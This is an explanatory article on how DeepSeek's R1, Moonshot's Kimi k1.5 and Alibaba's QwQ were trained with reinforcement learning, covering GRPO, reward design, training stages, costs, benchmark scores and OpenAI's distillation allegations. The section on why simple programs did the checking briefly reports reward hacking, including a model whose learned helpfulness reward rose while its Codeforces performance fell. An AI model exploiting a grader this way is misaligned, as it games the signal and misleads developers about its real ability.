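DeepSeek supplied more details on 17 September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. These included the number and type of training questions, many of the settings, a comparison of GRPO with an older algorithm, safety tests and the cost of training. A revised version of the original paper also contains them. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, and that the referees'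 comments had led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms. One referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

### How GRPO compares answers

Reinforcement learning works better when each answer is scored against how well the model normally does on that problem. A model learns little from another correct answer to an easy problem it always solves, and much more from a correct answer to one it nearly always gets wrong.

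The older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets this comparison from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, and it takes up memory and computation. Predicting the reward also gets harder as chains of thought grow longer, because the reasoning model may later retract what it has written.

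GRPO has no value model. For each question $q$, it samples a group of $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$, and gives each a reward $r_i$. It then calculates each answer's advantage, which is the distance of its reward from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model tries the potato problem four times and gets it right once.

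| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 322 kg | 1 | 1.73 |
| 46 kg | 0 | −0.58 |
| 312 kg | 0 | −0.58 |
| 329 kg | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer's reward is 0.75 above the mean, or 1.73 standard deviations, and each wrong answer's reward is 0.25 below it, or 0.58 standard deviations. Training makes the solution that ended in 322 more likely and the other three less likely.

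If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one would have had −1.73. If all four had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. A developer therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly sometimes but not always. For a weak base model, few hard questions meet that condition.

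GRPO uses the advantages to adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to increase

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated model, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the model that generated it, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The clip function limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, for example, the correct potato solution adds nothing more to the objective once it has become 20% more likely. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. During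 long training runs, DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, which allowed further drift.

The check covers only the final answer, so every token in a solution receives the same advantage. If the chain that ends in 322 includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. Training comes to favor useful habits only over many samples, because they appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

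DeepSeek later compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a small mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that determines how much it relies on the value model's predictions for the rest of an answer. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where the actual final reward replaces those predictions and the value model supplies only a baseline, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it needed less tuning and less memory.

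The comparison suggests that the exact algorithm was not decisive, although it covers only one small model and one test and can't show that the two algorithms would have performed equally at R1's scale. PPO had been public since 2017, and a rival who tuned it carefully could probably have got much of the same benefit, while one who kept the default setting might have concluded that reinforcement learning did not work very well.

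### Why simple programs did the checking

R1-Zero's training used two kinds of reward. The accuracy reward was for correct answers. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could check it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code on test cases. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between two markers, apart from the answer. The prompt described this layout but gave no advice about how to reason, because DeepSeek wanted to see which methods the model would develop on its own.

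The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. The total, about 88,000, is well below the 144,000 questions in the February 2024 experiment, so R1-Zero's much larger gains did not come from having more problems.

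The test cases from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests for 7,655 problems. To make the checks reliable, DeepSeek threw out tests that correct submissions failed, then selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect ones.

DeepSeek did not use learned graders to score either whole answers or single steps on reasoning tasks. It said that a model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes (reward hacking) during a long training run, and that retraining the grader to prevent this takes extra computation and complicates training.

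DeepSeek had taken a different approach in February 2024, when Shao and colleagues used a learned reward model to score answers in GRPO. Grading each step worked better than grading whole answers, and GRPO with a learned grader beat a method that only checked final answers. But that method also reinforced all correct answers equally and never penalised wrong ones, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the learned grader. R1-Zero combined the final-answer check with GRPO's penalty for wrong answers. It also trained for thousands of steps, which would have given it much more opportunity to exploit a flawed grader.

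DeepSeek published one clear example of reward hacking. When it trained a model with a learned grader for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. The example supports DeepSeek's decision not to use learned graders for reasoning tasks, but it doesn't prove the decision was necessary, because a grader trained to judge mathematics might have been harder to exploit.

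### R1-Zero learned without worked examples

Developers normally fine-tune a base model on example answers before they start reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped that step and trained V3-Base with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for o1 in September.

The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave R1-Zero's final AIME score as 71.0%, slightly below o1's. The revision raised that score, and also raised the model's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond from 73.3% to 75.8%, but left its results on MATH (95.9%) and Codeforces (a rating of 1,444) unchanged. Even by the lower AIME figure, R1-Zero gained 55 points during training. A year earlier, the same algorithm had raised a much smaller model's MATH score by five points.

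R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. The MATH benchmark has five levels of difficulty, and R1-Zero soon reached 90–95% accuracy on the three easiest. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. DeepSeek found that words that suggest the model is checking itself, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

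In the January paper, DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in which a partly trained model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. Hunter Lightman had seen similar behavior in a training run at OpenAI. Both teams were rewarding correct answers when they found that their models had started to fix their own mistakes.

R1-Zero learned only part of this from rewards. V3-Base had already been trained on a large number of worked solutions, and DeepSeek acknowledged that this text enabled the model to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The experiment shows that a strong base model can become a reasoning model without a special set of examples, but leaves open whether a model could learn to reason from rewards alone.

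R1-Zero was poor as a product. It mixed languages within a single chain of thought, and its answers were hard to read. On IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, it scored 46.6%, compared with 86.1% for the V3 chatbot. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, it scored 12.2%, compared with 49.6% for V3.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek started again from V3-Base to train R1, this time in four stages.

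DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long chains of thought, which it called cold-start data. To make them, it had R1-Zero attempt thousands of varied problems, kept the correct and readable solutions, and used V3 to tidy the language. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, another model imitated their rewrites, and people checked the results. R1's habit of thinking aloud as "I" comes largely from this editing. In the revised paper, DeepSeek cautioned that this style reflected its design choices and was not evidence of human-like intelligence.

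The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as for R1-Zero, with an added reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly reduced programming scores. DeepSeek used it anyway because it made the reasoning more readable.

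DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate training data for the third stage. It sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It used V3 to check some of these against reference answers. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on the combined set, in effect distilling the intermediate model into the base model, and discarded the intermediate model. The full set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining.

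The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, on both reasoning and general requests. Simple programs still checked answers to the reasoning problems, but for general requests DeepSeek used models trained on ranked responses as graders. It graded helpfulness on the final answer alone, to interfere as little as possible with the chain of thought, and harmlessness on both the reasoning and the answer.

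The scores below show the effect of each stage on AIME and on two groups of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, medium | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 58.8% | 17.1% |
| V3-Base after cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0% | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| After filtered fine-tuning | 78.1% | 81.4% | 33.2% |
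| R1, after second reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 83.5% | 34.4% |

On AIME, the four-stage process left R1 only 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero, less than one problem out of 30. On a 2024 Chinese mathematics competition, R1 scored 78.8%, lower than R1-Zero's 88.1%. The extra stages therefore did little for competition mathematics, but they helped a great deal with programming and made the model a usable assistant. R1's Codeforces rating reached 2,029, and its IF-Eval score rose to 83.3%.

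In January, DeepSeek wrote that cold-start data led to better performance than R1-Zero's. The stage-by-stage scores support this for programming but not for AIME, where the model was still 3.9 points behind R1-Zero after its first round of reinforcement learning. The Nature version suggests that worked examples can hold a model back because people often leave out the reflection and checking that help it learn. The AIME scores fit this idea, but the language reward and a shorter training run could also explain the gap.

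### R1's scores next to o1's

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China.

| Test | o1, December 2024 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.7% | 71.5% |
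| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and programming, where automatic checks work best. It trailed o1 on advanced science and code editing, and was far behind on factual questions. V3 had scored only 24.9% on SimpleQA, and longer reasoning can't supply many facts the base model never learned. DeepSeek attributed the weaker code-editing result to a shortage of reinforcement learning data for software engineering.

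AIME 2024 is an imperfect test of R1 because the competition took place early in 2024 and V3-Base's training text, which runs to July of that year, may include the problems. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a ten-word sequence with test questions, but admitted that this filter would miss paraphrases. It later tried R1 on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1's score was about five points lower than on the 2024 problems, so memorisation can explain only a small part of its success.

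R1 wrote each solution in one continuous chain, without using a search program. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, it used 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on average and solved 61.8%. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 16 attempts hardly helped, even though those attempts used more tokens in total than R1 did. Separate attempts can't build on each other or fix earlier mistakes, as one long chain can.

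### The approaches DeepSeek abandoned

DeepSeek had tested the same guesses about o1 as the groups in Shanghai and Beijing. Its researchers had helped create Math-Shepherd, the public step grader that the Shanghai team found too weak for difficult problems. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the company's unsuccessful trials of process reward models and tree search.

DeepSeek tried process reward models and, like the other groups, had difficulty defining reasoning steps and labelling them reliably. It found that these models could help choose among finished answers or guide a search, but that their benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

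To try tree search, DeepSeek prompted the model to mark the steps of its solutions and trained a value model to guide the search. It used the search to find answers to a set of questions, trained both models on those answers, and repeated the process. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each step to keep the total manageable, but this tended to make the search settle on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also had difficulty training the value model well enough to keep improving the results, and AlphaGo had depended on that steady improvement.

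DeepSeek did not rule out either method. Microsoft's rStar-Math had just shown that search could work for a small model in mathematics. DeepSeek's account gives no scores for its attempts, so outsiders can't judge how close they came to working. It shows that DeepSeek made some of the same wrong guesses as other groups and had the resources to move on to another approach.

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves and did not use the extra reasoning effectively. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

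Factors other than size also mattered. In another experiment, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for about 10,000 steps. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. A small model with a strong mathematical background could evidently learn something from this method, but it remained far behind o1.

Distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning for small models. DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another to imitate the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. The first scored 47.0% on AIME and the second 72.6%. Even a distilled 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.5%. A group with limited computing power that wanted a good small model quickly therefore had more to gain from another company's reasoning model than from a description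 of how to train one. Somebody still had to create that stronger model by running reinforcement learning on a large base model.

### What the training cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. It trained R1 for about 80 hours on the same number of chips and used another 5,000 chip-hours to create the fine-tuning data.

| Part of the work | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
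|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

CTV News reported in September 2025 that this was the first estimate of R1's training cost that DeepSeek had released. The dollar figures were calculated from chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so they are not the amount DeepSeek paid.

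The total also leaves out the base model. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek said pretraining took 2.664 million H800 hours, or about $5.3 million at the same hourly price, which is 18 times the reported cost of turning V3-Base into R1. A company that already had a comparable base model could have rented enough chips for R1-Zero's successful run for about $200,000, but one starting from nothing would have needed millions.

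The table also omits the research that led up to the successful runs. DeepSeek first tested its approach on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and moved to the full-size model when the results looked promising. The failed trials of small models, tree search and process reward models are also missing from the table, as are the researchers' salaries and the price of buying the chips.

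DeepSeek also needed software that could keep 512 chips busy. During reinforcement learning, some answers finish after a few hundred tokens and others run to many thousands, so chips can sit idle until the longest answers finish. DeepSeek's system predicted several tokens at a time to speed up the slowest answers, and it checked finished answers while the model was still writing others. It grouped answers of different lengths into evenly sized batches for training. When one phase ended, it moved that phase's models out of the chips' memory to make room for the next. DeepSeek reused some of this engineering from V3, including the scheme for splitting the model across chips during training, and the reported cost of R1 does not include that earlier development work.

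## Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and Alibaba's QwQ

Two other Chinese companies built reasoning models in the same months as DeepSeek. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up known for its Kimi chatbot, introduced k0-math on 16 November 2024, four days before DeepSeek announced R1-Lite-Preview. Alibaba's Qwen team followed with QwQ-32B-Preview on 27 November. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, which scored about as well as o1 in mathematics.

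DeepSeek was therefore not alone. It is harder to tell whether Moonshot and Alibaba found the same method independently, because Moonshot published a detailed paper but Alibaba published very little.

### From k0-math to k1.5

Moonshot reported that k0-math scored 93.8% on MATH, compared with 90.0% for o1-mini and 85.5% for o1-preview, and that it also beat both models on questions from three Chinese entrance exams. It did less well on harder problems, reaching 83% of o1-mini's score on AIME. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, admitted that the model could overthink questions as easy as 1 + 1. The company did not release the weights or the training method, so rivals learned little from k0-math except that a second company had a working reasoning model.

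According to LongPort, Moonshot released k1, a model that could reason about images, in December and k1.5 in January. Unlike R1, k1.5 also accepts images.

| Test | o1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 77.5% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Codeforces, percentile | 94th | 94th |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.2% | 62.5% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 71.0% | 74.9% |
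| MMMU (university questions with images) | 77.3% | 70.0% |

Moonshot compared k1.5's mathematics results with the o1 scores that OpenAI had published in September. The December version of o1 was slightly ahead of k1.5 on both tests. The difference on AIME was about half a problem out of 30, so Moonshot could fairly say that it had matched o1 in mathematics, though it had not matched o1 in every subject.

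### What Moonshot learned from OpenAI's examples and talks

Flood Sung, who led reinforcement learning at Moonshot, published an essay in January 2025 on how the team realized that long chains of thought were important and how it trained k1.5. BestHub's *Why Long CoT and In‑Context RL Are the Next Frontier for LLMs* appears to be a condensed version. It does not name Sung, but its argument fits Moonshot's paper, and it mentions Mooncake, the system Moonshot built to run Kimi.

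The account begins with OpenAI's sample chains of thought, in which o1 made mistakes, wrote phrases such as "but, wait" and tried again. It also restated problems, drew analogies and broke tasks into parts, in no fixed order. The author concluded that nobody had imposed a structure on the reasoning.

Two OpenAI researchers had made similar arguments in public talks. Noam Brown said a model should be able to search for an answer by itself, as AlphaGo searched for a move. Hyung Won Chung said a fixed reasoning structure limits a model, and that developers should give it an incentive and let it find its own way of thinking.

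Moonshot decided that the model could search within its own text, while other groups took the comparison with AlphaGo as a reason to write a search program. If the model writes "17 × 7 = 129", then "wait, that's wrong", then "17 × 7 = 119", it has tried a branch, judged it and gone back, as a tree search does. Moonshot argues formally in its paper that the contents of a search tree can be written out as one long sequence, so a model with enough room to write can learn to search without a separate program.

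Because nobody could reliably judge the value of an intermediate step, the author proposed a positive reward for any chain of thought that reached the right answer, even if it contained mistakes, and a negative reward for any that did not. REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, could then train the model. During training, the model's answers became longer and more accurate.

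Moonshot had hesitated partly because long outputs cost more than the long inputs it specialised in. A model can process an input in parallel, but it has to write its output one token at a time. The author argued that performance should come before cost.

This account was written after the team had succeeded, and it includes little about failed experiments. But k0-math's launch 65 days after OpenAI's announcement is good evidence that the team found a workable approach quickly. Much of the help came from OpenAI, whose researchers were explaining their general outlook in public while the company kept its training method secret.

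### How Moonshot trained k1.5

Moonshot began with its own base model, whose size it did not disclose. It measured the difficulty of each training problem by having an earlier version of the model try it ten times and calculating the share of correct answers. Moonshot removed multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions and proofs. It also removed any problem whose answer the model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning, because a lucky guess would reward a chain of thought that had nothing to do with the answer.

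The team then fine-tuned the model on a small set of long solutions, generated with carefully written prompts and checked for correctness. The solutions showed the model how to plan, check its work, reflect and try alternatives. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this start enabled k1.5 to devise its own strategies during reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had managed without such a start, though DeepSeek added one for R1.

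#### The policy update

For each problem $x$, the model samples several complete solutions, and each solution $y$ earns a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. In each round, Moonshot looked for a model $\pi_\theta$ that earns more reward without moving far from the current model, $\pi_i$:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_i).$$

The setting $\tau$ determines how strongly the second term holds the model back. This problem has an exact solution, which multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

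$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\tau}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model solves the potato problem 25% of the time and $\tau$ is 1. Correct solutions gain a factor of 2.72 over wrong ones, and the ideal updated model would be right 48% of the time.

No one can set a neural network's probabilities directly, so Moonshot trained the model towards this ideal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an equation that the ideal model satisfies for every solution, and training minimises the squared error in that equation:

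$$\left(r-\tau\log Z-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_i(y\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

The term $\tau\log Z$ is awkward to calculate, and Moonshot found that the average reward of the sampled solutions, $\bar r$, worked well in its place. With $k$ solutions per problem, the update then follows

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[(r_j-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)-\frac{\tau}{2}\nabla\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}{\pi_i(y_j\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

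The first part makes better-than-average solutions more likely, and the second limits the change. If one of four solutions to the potato problem is correct, it gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO divides these weights by their standard deviation, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. The two teams started from different formulas and reached nearly the same rule.

Moonshot also tested a version that learned only from correct solutions, much as STaR does. It needed more samples to reach the same accuracy, so penalizing wrong solutions helped.

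#### No search, step grader or value model

Moonshot wrote that Kimi k1.5 does not rely on tree search, value functions or process reward models. It objected in particular to value functions, such as PPO's value model. If the model writes "17 × 7 = 129", a value function would mark the chain of thought down at that point, but the model needs to learn from chains in which it makes such a mistake, notices it and recovers. Moonshot therefore rewarded the whole chain based on its final answer.

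Moonshot used a learned model to check mathematics answers, since the same answer can be written in many forms. This model was given the reference answer and reasoned about whether Kimi's answer was equivalent. In spot checks it was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for a conventional reward model that gave a score without reasoning. Comparing an answer with a known solution is much easier than grading a step of reasoning. For programming, Moonshot ran the code on automatically generated test cases.

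Training also moved from easier problems to harder ones, and the team sampled problems more often if the model still failed them.

#### Long answers and unfinished ones

Moonshot let the context, which holds the problem and everything the model has written, grow to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy and answer length rose together during training, most clearly on hard problems. But long answers could leave chips idle, as at DeepSeek.

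Moonshot dealt with this by reusing partly finished answers, a technique it called partial rollouts. If the limit is 16,000 tokens per round and an answer needs 40,000, the system stops after 16,000, saves the text and continues from there in the next round. The answer takes three rounds, without delaying shorter ones. Only the newest piece has to come from the current model. The system reuses the earlier pieces, which slightly older versions wrote, so the training data is a little out of date. The system also detected answers that had begun to repeat themselves, stopped them early and penalised them.

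#### The length penalty

Longer reasoning was useful up to a point. Moonshot found that k1.5, like k0-math, tended to overthink, and it added a reward for brevity. For a solution of length $\ell$, in a group whose shortest and longest solutions have lengths $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$, it calculated

$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}.$$

A correct solution receives $\lambda$, and a wrong one receives $\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is negative and zero otherwise. If the solutions in a group range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a correct solution gets +0.5 at 1,000 tokens, zero at 3,000 and −0.5 at 5,000. A wrong solution of 1,000 tokens gets no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for giving up quickly. The system multiplied the result by a weight and added it to the main reward. Because the penalty slowed learning at the start, Moonshot switched it on only after an initial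 period of training.

#### From long reasoning to short

Moonshot also wanted a model that answered briefly but kept some of what the long-reasoning model had learned. It tried four ways to get one:

- averaging the weights of the long-reasoning model and a short-answer model
- sampling eight solutions to each problem and fine-tuning on the shortest correct one
- training the model to prefer short correct solutions to longer ones
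- running a second round of reinforcement learning with the length penalty and a lower limit on length

The last method was the most token-efficient. The resulting short model scored 60.8% on AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens per answer, and Moonshot's best short-model result on MATH was 94.6%. Moonshot advertised gains of up to 550% over other short-answer models, but that figure comes from a comparison with GPT-4o, which scored only 9.3% on AIME. Still, the result shows that a model can keep part of the ability it gained through long reasoning when its answers are much shorter.

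Moonshot offered k1.5 through its own services and published a detailed account of the method, but it did not release the weights, so other developers could not build on the model.

### What Alibaba released and explained

Alibaba, by contrast, released the weights of its 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B-Preview, for anyone to download and use under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In *QwQ*, Willison (2024) called the model "clearly inspired by" OpenAI's work on o1. It came out 76 days after OpenAI's announcement and was the first reasoning model from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba that outsiders could run on their own machines, since neither k0-math nor R1-Lite-Preview had public weights.

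BestHub's *Exploring the Limits and Benchmarks of Qwen’s QwQ‑32B‑Preview AI Model* lists the model's scores as 50.0% on AIME, 90.6% on MATH and 65.2% on GPQA. The model beat o1-preview on AIME and MATH but trailed it on GPQA. DeepSeek later listed a lower GPQA score for the model, 54.5%, so its standing in science is less clear than in mathematics.

Alibaba introduced the preview with a lyrical essay that compared the model's understanding to a flower opening in the sun and said almost nothing about training. The company warned that the model mixed languages and could get stuck in circular reasoning. R1-Zero also mixed languages, but this is weak evidence that Alibaba used the same method, because a model could also learn to do this by imitating mixed-language solutions.

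In February 2025, Alibaba showed a larger model, QwQ-Max-Preview. Qwen said it planned to release the weights of QwQ-Max, along with smaller models such as QwQ-32B. It released QwQ-32B first, on 5 March, again under the Apache 2.0 licence.

| Test | QwQ-32B | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 73.1% | 71.6% |

Alibaba stressed that R1 had 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as QwQ-32B. This difference greatly affects how much memory each model needs. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, listed compressed versions of Alibaba's model of 17 to 35 gigabytes, small enough for a well-equipped personal computer. The difference has much less effect on the computation per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, while QwQ-32B uses 32 billion.

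This time Alibaba outlined the training. It started with a "cold-start" version of the model, as DeepSeek had for R1, and ran reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. According to *QwQ* (2025), a blog post that quotes the announcement, the rewards came from a verifier that checked final answers in mathematics and a server that ran the code against test cases. A shorter second stage used a general reward model and fixed rules to improve abilities such as following instructions. Alibaba did not describe the algorithm, the problems, the compute or the source of the worked examples.

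QwQ-32B's result complicates DeepSeek's finding that distillation works better than reinforcement learning for small models. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had brought Qwen2.5-32B to only 47.0% on AIME, and *DeepSeek R1 Kimi k1.5* (2025), a set of notes on the two papers, concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning gives a small model minimal gains. Alibaba then reached 79.5% with a model of the same size from the same Qwen2.5 family. The cold start may explain much of the difference, since DeepSeek's trial had none. If the worked examples in the cold start came from a stronger reasoning model, part of QwQ-32B's score would also be due to distillation.

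### How independent the three teams were

By March 2025, all three companies had described broadly similar training.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi k1.5 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a few thousand long solutions | a small set of long solutions | a cold-start model, details undisclosed |
| Check on mathematics | fixed rules | a model that compares the answer with a reference | an accuracy verifier |
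| Check on programming | test cases | test cases | test cases |
| Update | GRPO | squared-error update with an average-reward baseline | undisclosed |
| Control of length | no length penalty | length penalty | undisclosed |
| Weights released | yes | no | yes |

The similarity between DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods is the most informative. The two companies presented their results on the same day, so neither could have built its system from the other's paper. Their differences also look like the work of separate teams. Moonshot trained with longer contexts, penalised length and used a learned model to compare answers, while DeepSeek avoided learned graders for reasoning and let its answers get longer. Yet both rewarded each solution as a whole based on its final answer, compared it with other solutions to the same problem, and left out the search programs and step graders that much of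 the field was working on.

Alibaba's work is weaker evidence of independent discovery. The preview shows that a third team could produce strong results by November, but not how it did so. Alibaba described its method six weeks after R1, and the opening of its post, reproduced in AI News Hub's *QwQ-32B*, cites R1's cold-start data and multi-stage training as an example of what reinforcement learning can do. Alibaba may have been using the same approach all along, or it may have adopted parts of it from DeepSeek.

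The teams could also learn from one another before January. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, and from late November anyone could read the chains of thought from R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ. Hu treated those two models and k0-math as clues to how o1 worked, and engineers at the three companies could do the same. But k0-math came first, so Moonshot already had a working reasoning model when the other two appeared.

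Moonshot could have gained knowledge by hiring people from OpenAI or DeepSeek, but the careers of its best-known people do not suggest this. Sung worked at ByteDance and a company called Inspir AI before joining Moonshot in 2023. Yang had earlier been at Google Brain and at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, according to Ermao in *Kimi's problem is not with its competitors, but with its starting point*. Neither had worked at OpenAI or DeepSeek. A less prominent employee could still have brought in useful knowledge, or researchers in the same city could have talked.

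OpenAI's hints are a more serious weakness in the claim of independence. All three teams could read its announcement and its sample chains of thought. Moonshot went from those hints to k0-math in about nine weeks. DeepSeek and Moonshot worked out the missing steps separately, but both already knew from OpenAI what general approach to try.

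## Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's outputs

OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek built R1 so quickly by distilling OpenAI's models, which means training on their outputs. If R1 learned to reason by imitating o1, the 130 days measure how fast a company can copy a product that is already on sale, and are only weak evidence of how long a training method stays secret.

The accusation combines three claims:

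- DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's reasoning.
- DeepSeek used other OpenAI outputs, such as answers or grades from GPT-4o.
- The web pages in V3-Base's training text included answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1 would be a copy of o1 only if the claim about o1's reasoning were true. The best evidence for that claim would be a match between OpenAI's records of what DeepSeek's staff requested and the examples DeepSeek used for fine-tuning. OpenAI could also compare R1's chains of thought with o1's raw ones, which only OpenAI has. If another group got similar results by following DeepSeek's training method without any o1 data, that would show that DeepSeek didn't need o1 data, but not that it hadn't used any.

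OpenAI's records and DeepSeek's fine-tuning data would also help settle whether DeepSeek used other outputs. The claim about web pages needs less investigation because DeepSeek has conceded it.

### What OpenAI alleged

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to Report.az's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in a television interview that there was "substantial evidence", but did not describe it. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that OpenAI declined to give details.

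The most specific information at the time came from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* cites a Bloomberg report that in late 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts that they believed were affiliated with DeepSeek. The timing is consistent with copying, since DeepSeek was then working on its reasoning models. But the amount of data doesn't show which OpenAI model produced it or whether DeepSeek trained on it.

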